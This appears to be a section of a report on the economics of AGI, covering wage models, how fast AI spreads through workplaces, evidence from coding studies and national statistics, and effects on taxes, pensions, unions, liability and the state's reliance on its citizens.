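Automation lowers wages by taking tasks away from people, but it also raises them by making the economy more productive, which increases the value of the tasks people still do. Korinek and Suh show that wages can fall well before machines can do everything.

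In an economy with 100 equally important tasks and ten machines for every worker, where a machine is exactly as good as a worker at any task it can do, wages depend on how many tasks machines can do. If machines can do only 50, the much smaller number of workers has to cover the other half, so an extra worker is worth much more than an extra machine. Once machines can do 91, all the workers move to the remaining nine, and each of those tasks has about as much labour as each automated task has machinery. An extra worker is then worth no more than an extra machine, and the wage falls to the return on a machine. In a similar case with an elasticity of 0.2, Korinek and Suh calculate that wages rise until machines do about 80% of tasks, and then drop by about 85%.

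Building more machines postpones the drop in wages because it makes workers scarce again relative to machines. Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and capital accumulation. The table shows results from their formulas and main settings for an economy in which some tasks are never automated.

| Remaining human tasks that machines take over each year | Long-run wage growth per year |
|---|---|
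| 1% | 2% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 15% | 6% |
| 18% or more | 0% |

Faster automation helps workers up to a rate of 9%. Above that, it outpaces the supply of new machines, and at 18% wages stop growing. These figures assume that people save 56% of output. If they saved 25%, the same reasoning implies that wages would stop growing at 2.5%. A rate of automation that raises wages in an economy with very high savings could therefore lower them in an ordinary one.

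In this model, wages always collapse if machines become able to do every task. If full automation takes twenty years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before it is complete, while if it takes five years, they collapse after about three. With the paper's starting values, wages end up about 64% lower than they began, even though output is growing by 18% a year.

Wages can recover after a collapse. In another simulation, machines quickly take over a large share of tasks but leave a long tail of difficult ones. Wages collapse, then start rising again from about the ninth year, once there are enough machines to make workers scarce by comparison. Of the simulations, this one is closest to what would happen if machines met the Charter definition by doing most work and then stopped advancing.

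Two further assumptions have opposite effects on wages. If production also needs a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, Korinek and Suh find that wages eventually fall to what a machine earns, even when automation is slow. If machines also do research, better technology makes every input more productive, including human labour, and wages can grow quickly even after a collapse. Korinek and Suh expect both effects but don't model them together.

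### Why pay may end up tied to the cost of computing

In Restrepo's model, once machines can do everything, a person's wage is set by the value of the computing power needed to replace them. Suppose it takes 100 units of computing power to do a bookkeeper's job for a year, and each unit could earn $150 doing something else. A firm that employs a bookkeeper frees computing power worth $15,000, so competition between firms pushes the bookkeeper's pay up to that amount. No employer would pay more, because a machine would be cheaper. People therefore end up doing the work that is most expensive for machines to copy. If the bookkeeper could also teach in a nursery, and copying that job would take 400 units, they could earn up to $60,000 by teaching.

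Pay in this world is above zero because computing power always has some other valuable use. Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment*, claims that AGI would push wages to zero, but this conflicts with the paper's own wage formula, in which each worker becomes more valuable as the number of workers shrinks.

In Restrepo's model, wages also stop rising with output. If firms build twice as many computers, output roughly doubles, but each unit of computing power still earns $150 and the bookkeeper still earns $15,000. The labour share therefore falls towards zero, and nearly all income goes to the owners of computing power. Wages can keep growing if science is automated too. Restrepo's equations imply that if computing power grows by 30% a year and ideas are as hard to find as in the US data, wages grow by about 10% a year while output grows by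 40%, so workers would get much richer even as their share of income fell towards zero.

Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs more of to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which it doesn't. Bottleneck work probably includes energy and logistics, while hospitality and live performance are probably supplementary. In his account, machines eventually take over all bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. Pay for that work would still be below the cost of having a machine do it, because otherwise firms would automate it too.

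Korinek and Suh are more hopeful about "nostalgic jobs", such as priest and judge, which society keeps for people even though machines could do them. If there are enough of these jobs, wages can keep growing, because in their model every task is essential and nothing replaces a human judge. Restrepo assumes that enough computing power can make up for a missing human touch, and asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if a tireless machine with the skill of the world's best were always available. Some people surely would, and their number would affect everyone's wages.

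Restrepo also argues that workers as a group can't lose from AGI. They could set up a zone without it and go on working as before, so an efficient economy must pay them at least as much in total as they earned before AGI. This is compatible with Korinek and Suh's wage collapse, because Restrepo's argument holds only if human skill and computing power are the only scarce inputs. Real workers also use machinery, buildings and land, and a zone without AGI would have to bid for those against a much richer economy. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, the wage after the collapse is exactly what a worker produces with no machinery. So workers can always earn what they could produce with their bare hands, which is a lot less than most people earn now.

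Restrepo replies that people also own land and other scarce inputs, so total income from everything except computing would still rise. But a rise in the total would be little help to someone who rents their home and owns no land.

The path to this world depends on whether computing power or algorithms limit automation. If computing power is the limit, machines take over tasks gradually and total wages rise throughout. If algorithms are the limit, each breakthrough can suddenly cut the pay of a group of workers. Computing power looks scarce at present. Restrepo's figures imply that all the world's computers could match about a million human brains at most, while Erdil and Besiroglu estimated 100 million. Both figures are out of date, but even the higher one is far below the billions of people who work.

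Restrepo's results depend on machines being able to do all essential work at some finite cost. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model (2025)* drops that assumption for physical work and finds that human labour remains necessary if even one essential physical task is impossible to automate. In Jones and Tonetti's model, permanent bottlenecks push labour's share of income towards 100%, because machines make everything else so plentiful that nearly all income goes to the people who do the remaining tasks.

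Those people might be few. Korinek and Suh consider workers who differ in the hardest task they can do. In their model, as machines improve, a shrinking group at the top earns more and more, while everyone else's pay falls to the cost of using a machine instead. The high earners needn't be today's professionals. If machines could do desk work but not repair old buildings, electricians would earn high wages until enough other people had trained as electricians.

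## How fast would such systems spread through real workplaces?

Machines can't change growth or wages much until firms use them. Some researchers expect that to take decades, however good the machines are. Others think a machine that could do a whole job would spread about as fast as companies could pay for the computing power.

### Decades, as with electricity

The best-known case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. They expect people and institutions to set the pace of AI's spread, as happened with those earlier technologies.

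They separate several stages that forecasts often merge. Invention produces a method, such as the large language model, and innovation turns it into a product, such as an AI code editor. Individuals then try the product and learn what it is useful for. Finally, firms, industries and sometimes laws adapt to it, which takes the longest, according to an account O'Reilly published. A better model speeds up the first stage but has little direct effect on the last. In slides with the same title as the essay, Narayanan also warns that tests of models don't show whether products are useful.

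Factory electrification is the standard example. The first power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories got most of the benefit in the 1920s. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long shaft through the building, and belts carried the motion to each machine. Many early adopters replaced the engine with a large electric motor, kept the shafts, and gained little. The big gains came later, when engineers gave each machine its own small motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work instead of lining them up along a shaft. But that often required a new building, and few owners would pull down a factory that still made money. The economic historian Paul David made the comparison with computers famous in 1990, when people were asking why computers had done so little for productivity.

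Steam power was also slow to bring economic gains. The historian Nicholas Crafts, cited in an IMF article (2025), found that the gains came only after 1830, about half a century after James Watt's engines went on sale. The industries that used steam were at first too small to noticeably affect the whole economy, and moving workers into factories took time.

### A machine that fits the existing job

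The opposing argument is that employers could adopt some systems without reorganizing work around them. A system that could do everything a remote worker does would read the same emails, use the same software and take instructions from the same manager. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called this a "drop-in remote worker" in 2024. He expected it to be easier to adopt than the weaker systems before it, because those need people to build tools and procedures around them. If he is right, adoption could be slow for years and then speed up sharply.

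The ease of copying AI strengthens the case for fast adoption. A bookkeeper takes years to train and can then do only one person's work. Once an AI can do the job, a firm can run as many copies as its computing power allows, without further training. Adoption also wouldn't depend on existing firms, because start-ups could enter the market more easily than new manufacturers could in 1900, when they had to put up a building first. If a start-up offered reliable accounts at a tenth of the usual price, clients could switch to it before established firms had changed their procedures.

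Some delays would remain because certain jobs legally require a licensed person, the supply of chips is limited, and even a very able new employee needs time to learn how a particular office works. These delays seem more likely to last years than decades, though changing the law could take longer.

In a second reply, the essay *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but argues that this wouldn't show that AI resembles earlier technologies.

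Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* compares Narayanan and Kapoor's view with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company develops superintelligence largely inside its own laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor think that progress depends on alternating between research and real use. The main disagreement may be over whether AI has to learn a job by doing it in real offices. If it does, its abilities can't get far ahead of adoption, but if developers can teach it the job in the laboratory, it could arrive in offices already able to do the work.

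### What would tell the two apart?

Today's best systems still fail at most freelance projects, so their slow adoption can't refute the drop-in argument, which is about a machine nobody has built. But the two sides predict different outcomes as systems improve.

If the drop-in argument is right, firms should increasingly benefit soon after a new model comes out, whether or not they have reorganised. The gains should also reach the finished product instead of just creating a backlog for the next person in the process. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the gains should depend on practice and reorganisation, and firms with old systems should lag.

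National statistics offer a slower test. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) sorts public data into three groups: capabilities and costs, investment and adoption, and productivity and jobs. Earlier technologies affected the economy in roughly that order. If the delay between changes in the first group and changes in the last gets shorter with each generation of AI, that would support the view that such systems will spread quickly.

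### Twice as many code changes

Programming offers the best early evidence because programmers adopted AI sooner than most people and their tools record what they do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before the changes go into the product.

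The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The company therefore reached its target, but only in the tenth month. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers hadn't simply cut their work into smaller pieces.

AI probably didn't cause all of this increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, adjusting for changes that affected the whole company in the same month. They estimated that AI use multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred across the company at once and could have come from AI, for example through better automatic review, or from other causes.

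The pattern of the gains looks much like that of electrification. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer started using AI, and most of the remaining gain came with continued use. Heavy users roughly tripled their output while light users gained nothing, although productive people may also choose to use AI more. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older repositories the estimate was 12%, too small to distinguish from no effect. The company's oldest code dates from 2012, and AI may be less useful there for the same reason that electric motors did little for a factory designed around a drive shaft.

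The study also covers the release of three new models. None of them gave AI users a clear extra gain over colleagues who weren't using AI, which counts against the idea that better models bring immediate benefits. This evidence is weak because only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release, and the comparison can't detect an improvement that helped everybody.

At one company, the share of pull requests labelled as written by AI rose from almost nothing to about 90% in little more than a year. Monthly spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer, which is still far less than a programmer's salary. The researchers treat their result as an upper bound for other companies, because this one was keen on AI and put no limit on spending. Even so, a firm that wants to reorganise around AI evidently doesn't need the decades that electrification took.

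### Far fewer extra releases

More code is useful only if it ends up in software that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had access to the tools. The table shows the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

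| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool (1 = before) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to bottlenecks, because people still have to review the code and prepare the release. They estimate a very low elasticity of substitution, 0.25, between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage. In a simple case with this elasticity and two equally important inputs, unlimited code with no extra human effort would raise output by only 26%.

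The figures also give rough evidence that more autonomous tools are not getting past the bottleneck. Autocomplete alone raised commits by 36% and releases by 10%, so the gain in releases was 28% as large as the gain in commits. With all three kinds of tool, it was only 17% as large. Each generation helped developers release more software, but a smaller share of the extra work reached users than before. To reverse that trend, a drop-in worker would have to take over reviewing and releasing as well.

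Demand may be another limit. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. The data don't show which explanation is right, and they exclude software that companies write for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit.

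### Can people check the work fast enough?

Reviewing became the bottleneck at the company that He and colleagues studied. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number while reviewers grew to only 1.5 times theirs, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to read.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts a shortage of checking across the whole economy. In its model, agents' output grows faster than people's capacity to check it, because computing keeps getting cheaper while human time and experience don't. The danger is greatest for work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, which the paper calls the "Runaway Risk Zone". The argument is theoretical, so we can't tell from it how much of the economy falls into that zone.

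A shortage of checking slows adoption only if firms insist on checking, and sometimes they have little reason to. Suppose an AI prepares a set of accounts, an accountant would charge $200 to check it, and 5% of unchecked sets contain a mistake that costs $6,000. The expected loss is $300 a set, so a check that catches the mistakes is worth paying for. But if clients and the tax office bear half of the loss, the firm expects to lose only $150 and saves money by skipping the check. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that competition will push firms towards skipping checks. AI could then spread quickly and leave unnoticed errors.

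Human checking declined somewhat at the company in He and colleagues' study. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The obvious reply to the checking problem is to let AI do some of the checking. At this company, there was no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, and AI users didn't need to make noticeably more follow-up bug fixes. But these measures don't capture slow damage, such as code that works today but that nobody will understand in three years.

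Using AI to check AI works best when the two make different mistakes. Suppose an AI makes a mistake in 10 of every 100 sets of accounts, and a second AI catches 80% of the mistakes it can recognise. If it can recognise all of them, two faulty sets get through. If half are of a kind neither system recognises, six get through, and the firm may still believe that only two did. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* calls the result "false confidence". The Center for AI Safety's automated judge, which was too generous, is a real example.

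AI code review also creates some checking work for developers. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of the developers in one group said they checked whether AI comments on the code they reviewed were valid. The study found no evidence that AI review removes the problem of volume, although its correlations can't establish cause.

The need to check AI's work limits its use more in some kinds of work than in others. A computer can run a program's tests thousands of times at almost no cost. Advice about whether to close a factory can't be tested this way, because the results may take years to appear and the firm will never see what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

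### What the national figures show

Many firms now use AI, but few use it much. In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries around the end of 2025, described in American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 69% of firms reported using it. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed American executives and found adoption "widespread but shallow". The executives perceived larger productivity gains from AI than were measured. Employer surveys are therefore more reliable on whether a firm uses AI than on how much AI has helped it.

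The clearest effect on the US economy so far comes from building AI, not from using it. Furman (2026) reports in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that spending on data centres and their equipment has reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. But about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which doesn't add to American GDP. Using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, Furman estimates that this investment has raised GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the stock-market boom that came with it.

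The 0.3% estimate measures only the effect of the spending and leaves out any productivity gain from AI, so it would be the same if the data centres did nothing useful. Furman, an economist, believes a small gain has begun but calls the signs of it "debatable and not large".

Other economists disagree about those signs. Labour productivity, or output per hour of work, grew by roughly 2.5% in the year to early 2026. In February, Fortune (2026) reported Brynjolfsson's view that AI's effect was finally visible. The government had just cut its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, so the year's output had come from fewer extra workers than first estimated. The economist Torsten Slok saw no sign of AI in productivity, employment or inflation figures, or in the profit margins of most large companies outside the technology giants. A month later, Alex Imas sided with Brynjolfsson in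 *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, after a large upward revision of the data.

The sceptics have the stronger case for now. Federal Reserve researchers Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that most of the rise in productivity growth began before the current AI systems. Cakir Melek and Miller (2026) find in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* that productivity has grown faster in industries that use more AI, but that a handful of industries account for most of the national gain and AI use explains little of it. Total factor productivity is a stricter measure that removes the contribution of extra equipment. A version that also removes the effect of working people and machines harder grew by only 0.07% over the year, according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*.

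### How has Acemoglu's forecast held up?

In 2024 the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu published a forecast that became the standard reference for people who expect little from AI. Judging by the tasks models were meant to do at the time, he found it "difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains" (quoted in Wells 2026, *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*). He estimated that firms could profitably use AI for about 4.6% of the economy's work within ten years and would save about 14.4% of the cost of that work. Multiplying the two gives a rise in total factor productivity of about 0.66% over the decade, or roughly 0.07% a year.

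That equals the latest annual growth in the stricter productivity measure, but the match is a coincidence. The measure includes everything that affects productivity, so AI's contribution could be larger if something else was pulling the total down. Still, the national figures so far don't show that Acemoglu was too pessimistic.

His assumptions have held up less well. They came from studies of early chatbots, and programmers now gain much more from AI than the workers in most of those studies did. The result also depends heavily on the share of work that AI affects. If firms used AI for 20% of the economy's work and saved 30% of the cost, the same multiplication would give 6%, about nine times his estimate. That is still far from explosive growth, but the method was never meant for machines that can do most jobs. His estimate also covers ten years, and about eight of them remain.

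### Fewer first jobs

The strongest evidence of an effect on jobs concerns people at the start of their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no sign of widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. More experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

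The 19% gap is measured relative to less exposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that one young worker in five lost a job. If two groups of occupations each started with 100 young workers and the less exposed group grew to 110, a 19% gap would leave the more exposed group with about 89. The gap arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed them.

Two details suggest that AI is part of the cause. The declines are mostly in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks, while employment is flat or rising where people use it to help with their work. The gap also remains when the researchers exclude technology firms and allow for interest rates, which *'It's not going away'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) discusses as a rival explanation alongside earlier overhiring. But the gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, some of the trends began before generative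 AI, and the gap is larger in these payroll records than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore present their results as early warning signs, not as proof that AI caused the gap.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found little evidence that AI had raised unemployment. Recent graduates' unemployment rate was no higher than usual in the summer of 2026, and it hadn't risen significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. The only hint of an effect was some evidence of higher unemployment in occupations that people can do remotely.

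Both studies could be right. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a café is missing from the payroll of an exposed occupation but isn't unemployed. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, suggest that AI's effects may appear as slower hiring before higher unemployment. Slower hiring has other causes, and the whole American job market was weak by the end of the year. Econbrowser's *The Employment Release and Business Cycle Indicators* (2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected them to add 92,000. Later revisions could easily turn that small loss into a gain. Weak hiring is hardest on people looking for their first job, whether or not AI contributes to it.

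If AI is removing junior jobs, checking its work will get harder. Accountants learn to spot a suspicious ledger by keeping many ordinary ones. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* calls the loss of this training the "Missing Junior Loop". A firm that stops hiring juniors saves money now but may have too few people in ten years who can tell whether the AI is right.

SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a summer 2026 survey of 1,250 American workers. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9% said AI had helped them get a promotion or other advancement. The 3% amounts to fewer than forty people, and they may not know why their employer let them go. The survey also can't count jobs that firms decided not to advertise.

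Layoffs that companies blame on AI are even weaker evidence. A chief executive who hired too many people, or whose sales are falling, has a reason to blame AI, because investors may then see the layoffs as a sign of efficiency instead of a mistake. An employer who really is replacing people with AI may prefer not to say so, to avoid bad publicity. The announcements could therefore overstate or understate the number of jobs lost to AI.

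The AI boom also makes job losses from automation harder to see. Furman estimates that data centre construction and rising share prices have lowered the US unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points. Automation could have raised the rate by the same amount, and the two effects would have cancelled out. If the boom ended, unemployment would rise even if AI had replaced no workers, so the rise wouldn't be clear evidence of automation either.

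## How could such systems change the rules a society lives by?

Many rules work only because employers need people. A government can tax wages because firms pay them, and a union can threaten to strike because a firm loses money when its staff stay at home. People who expect AGI to change such rules usually argue in four steps:

1. Many institutions depend on human work being scarce.
2. Systems that met the Charter definition would end that scarcity.
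3. The institutions would then stop working as intended, even if nobody repealed a law.
4. This could happen faster than legislatures can write new rules.

Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, argues that the main theories of economics date from times when labour and expertise were always scarce. Ruan expects energy, land, minerals, human attention and trusted institutions to stay scarce after AGI, but wages might no longer reliably give people a claim on what the economy produces.

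The second step is weaker than it looks, because machines that did only "most" paid work could leave the remaining human work scarcer and better paid. The third step has to be tested separately for each rule.

### Taxes on wages

The US federal government collected $4,485 billion in the first ten months of its 2026 fiscal year, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Monthly Treasury Statement* (2026). Individual income taxes brought in $2,369 billion, and social insurance taxes, mostly payroll taxes on wages, brought in $1,523 billion. Together they made up 87% of the total, while corporate income tax made up 6.5%. In fiscal 2025 as a whole, the shares were 84% and 9%, based on figures in the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025).

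The 87% figure overstates how much the government depends on wages, because people also pay income tax on dividends, capital gains and business profits. A rough correction counts only social insurance taxes and the income tax employers withhold from pay. These taxes came to $3,230 billion, or about 65% of what the Treasury collected before refunds.

Suppose an American firm employs an unmarried bookkeeper for $60,000. The two split payroll taxes of about $9,200, and the bookkeeper owes roughly $5,000 in federal income tax, so the government gets about $14,200. The firm then replaces the bookkeeper with an AI that costs $10,000 a year, saving about $54,600. If the firm keeps the saving as profit, it owes 21% of that, or about $11,500, so the government recovers most of the lost tax. If competition forces the firm and its clients to pass the saving on to shoppers, nobody has extra profit to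 tax. And if the firm spends the saving on equipment that it can deduct immediately, it may owe nothing on the saving that year.

A 2025 law has already reduced corporations' tax payments by letting them deduct more of certain investments, according to CBO. In the first ten months of fiscal 2026, corporate tax receipts were 24% lower than a year earlier, during an investment boom. *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, by Ieong, Saputra and colleagues, argues that because most rich countries tax labour more heavily than capital, governments can't assume that growth from AI will bring in revenue at the usual rate.

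The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that opposes taxes on AI, thinks the danger to tax revenue is exaggerated. In the model described in its *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026), labour's share of income would have to fall from 57% to 52% in a single year before tax revenue dropped. That is about thirteen times as fast as capital's share of US income rose between 2000 and 2023. Such a rapid shift is very unlikely while AI spreads gradually, but in some models of full automation wages do collapse within a few years. A slower shift could still strain public budgets if revenue kept growing but more slowly than the cost of pensions and health care.

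Combined receipts from individual income and social insurance taxes show no sign of falling yet. They were 5.6% higher in the first ten months of fiscal 2026 than a year earlier.

### Health cover, pensions and schools

More than half of Americans under 65 get their health insurance through an employer, either their own or a relative's. Employers offer it partly to attract staff. Luke Drago's essay *The Intelligence Curse* describes technology companies offering free meals and laundry for the same reason when programmers were hard to find. A company that no longer competes for workers has little reason to offer either insurance or perks. The risk of losing insurance this way comes more from American rules than from AI. In Britain, where general taxation pays for most health care, people who lose their jobs keep their health cover, though the government still loses the tax on their wages.

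Public pensions depend on wages for both funding and eligibility. American payroll taxes for the retirement and disability funds raised $1,126 billion in the ten months to July 2026, while Social Security spent $1,384 billion. If those taxes had raised a tenth less, the gap would have grown from $258 billion to $371 billion. Workers also generally need about ten years of taxed work to qualify for a retirement pension. Someone no employer ever hired would not qualify, although the rule was meant to reward work rather than punish people who lack it.

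The effect on schools is less clear. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states paid for mass education largely because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. If machines did both jobs, that reason would disappear. Drago adds that parents might still want human teachers, but that this demand doesn't fund schools.

States have also had reasons to teach children besides preparing them for work, though. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan argued in 2022 that rulers often expanded primary schooling after civil conflict to make the population more obedient. A ruler with that aim would keep schools open after AGI. In a democracy, parents can also vote for schools whether or not their children will ever work. Early on, AGI is more likely to change what schools teach and how long people stay in them, since many students put up with years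 of training only because it leads to a salary.

### Strikes, and blame for an agent's mistakes

A strike works by costing the employer money. Suppose a strike costs a firm $100,000 a day, and meeting the workers' demands would cost it $2 million. Giving in is cheaper if the firm expects the strike to last more than 20 days. If AI can do 80% of the strikers' work, the daily loss falls to $20,000 and the break-even point rises to 100 days, longer than most workers can afford to strike. The workers still have the legal right to strike, but it gives them much less leverage. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to happen to unions. Workers in jobs that machines can't do would gain leverage instead, because more of the economy would depend on their work. For example, if machines did all the desk work, a strike by electricians could do severe damage.

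Liability rules largely assume that a person acted. If a bookkeeper makes a careless mistake in a client's tax return, the client can usually claim against the bookkeeper's employer. If an AI agent makes the mistake, the client might blame the firm that used it, the company that built it, or whoever gave it access to the accounts. Existing law can often settle simple cases. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

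Liability will be harder to assign when an agent works for weeks without supervision and does something neither its user nor its developer intended. One draft American bill, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

Another idea is to make the AI itself a legal person, as a company is, so that it could own property and be sued. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering this status for the most sophisticated robots, so that they would be responsible for repairing damage they cause. Pope Leo XIV argued against legal personhood for AI in a speech to scientists on 30 October 2026, warning that giving AI systems rights or personhood could obscure human responsibility (Catholic World News, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*,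 October 2026). He also said that people must keep oversight of decisions about life, freedom and the use of force.

His worry about responsibility is also practical. Suppose an AI with legal personality owns $10,000 and causes $1 million of damage. If only the AI is liable, the victim recovers 1% of the loss, and the people who profited from the AI owe nothing. Compulsory insurance could compensate the victim, but the law can require developers or users to buy it without making the AI a legal person. The need to compensate victims is therefore a weak reason for personhood.

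### States that no longer need their citizens

The political version of the argument is about why governments look after people. Kulveit and colleagues think that economies and states serve human interests for two reasons. People steer them openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and they also need people to keep them running, which limits how badly rulers and companies can treat the population. The second influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

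One argument is that a state depends on its citizens for three things. The first is tax revenue, which gives a government a reason to make its people productive. The second is security. Police officers and soldiers can refuse orders, and a ruler who abuses their families risks a coup. The third is the law, which people write, interpret and enforce with some discretion at every stage. AI could replace people in all three roles. It could also make surveillance good enough to stop a protest before it starts.

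In this account, companies hand decisions to AI because their rivals do, and states automate their armies because other states might. This can happen without an AI rebelling or anyone plotting. Each change makes the next one easier. For example, companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on lobbying against rules that would stop them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people may be richer than ever and still hold elections, but have little say over what the economy produces or what the government does. In "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to meet basic needs because machines outbid them for land and energy. The researchers think this could end in human extinction, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

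Drago starts from the Charter definition of AGI and focuses on money. He argues that powerful organisations care about ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because they can threaten the organisations' hold on power by voting or revolting. AGI would remove the first reason, and he calls the result the "intelligence curse". He expects it to begin once AI is better, cheaper, faster and more reliable than people at most economic activity, a stricter condition than the Charter's. He thinks societies would then have one to five years before the outcome became permanent.

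Drago and Rudolf Laine later expanded the essay into a series, *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). Laine's part of the argument concerns ambition. Today, even a very rich person who wants to do something difficult has to find talented people and persuade them to help, and those people can become rich and powerful themselves. If money could buy the same results from machines, whoever owned the most capital when AGI arrived might remain the richest and most powerful permanently.

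Existing budgets fit poorly with the claim that states invest in people only for a return. Social Security and Medicare made up 37% of US federal spending in the ten months to July 2026, and most of that money went to retired people who will never work again. But these people vote, which fits Drago's second reason and suggests that votes can protect people who have no economic value to the state. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that voting has worked only in societies where the state also needed most of the population. No country has yet shown whether voting works when the state doesn't need most of its people.

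*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a different objection, that gradual scenarios assume AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose their influence. This assumption is questionable, because a country with mass unemployment, failing public finances and angry voters might not keep building data centres on schedule. An interruption could save people's influence, but it could also be a collapse. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats the breakdown of democratic institutions as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome that deserves attention because it would be so bad. That seems more defensible than Drago's view that the breakdown will happen by default.

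### Are oil-rich states a good comparison?

Both accounts rely on a comparison with rentier states, which get most of their revenue from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing their people. If a ruler can pay the army with oil revenue, educating the population brings in little extra money and may create opponents.

The evidence supports part of this comparison. Ross (2013) reviews the research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and finds robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. But a resource that keeps dictators in power doesn't necessarily turn democracies into dictatorships, and the comparison would have to show that it does to apply to countries like the United States.

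Oil states also differ widely in how much their people benefit from the money. Drago uses figures from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share the money when they feel threatened, and Oman's sultan faced an armed rebellion in the 1970s. If they are right, AI could be worse than oil, because a ruler with automated police and soldiers would have less to fear.

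*Position* (2026), which argues for taxing AI use, does not account for this variety. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman and hard to reconcile with Oman's record on child deaths.

Norway is the best-known oil state that stayed democratic. It had universal suffrage, strong trade unions and a working tax system for decades before it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it now saves much of the income in a public fund. Drago says Norway's approach might solve the intelligence curse, and that voters in healthy democracies could prevent it. Norway had these institutions before it had oil, which suggests that a country should settle who owns the wealth from AI before that wealth arrives.

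But Norway is only a partial test. Most Norwegians work outside the oil industry and pay substantial taxes on their wages, so their government never stopped needing them. In *Why some countries are immune from the resource curse*, Aytaç, Mousseau and Örsün (2014) look for the explanation in the kind of economy a country has and the norms that go with it. If a population used to earning its living through contracts is what protects a democracy, AGI could weaken that protection, which oil did not do in Norway.

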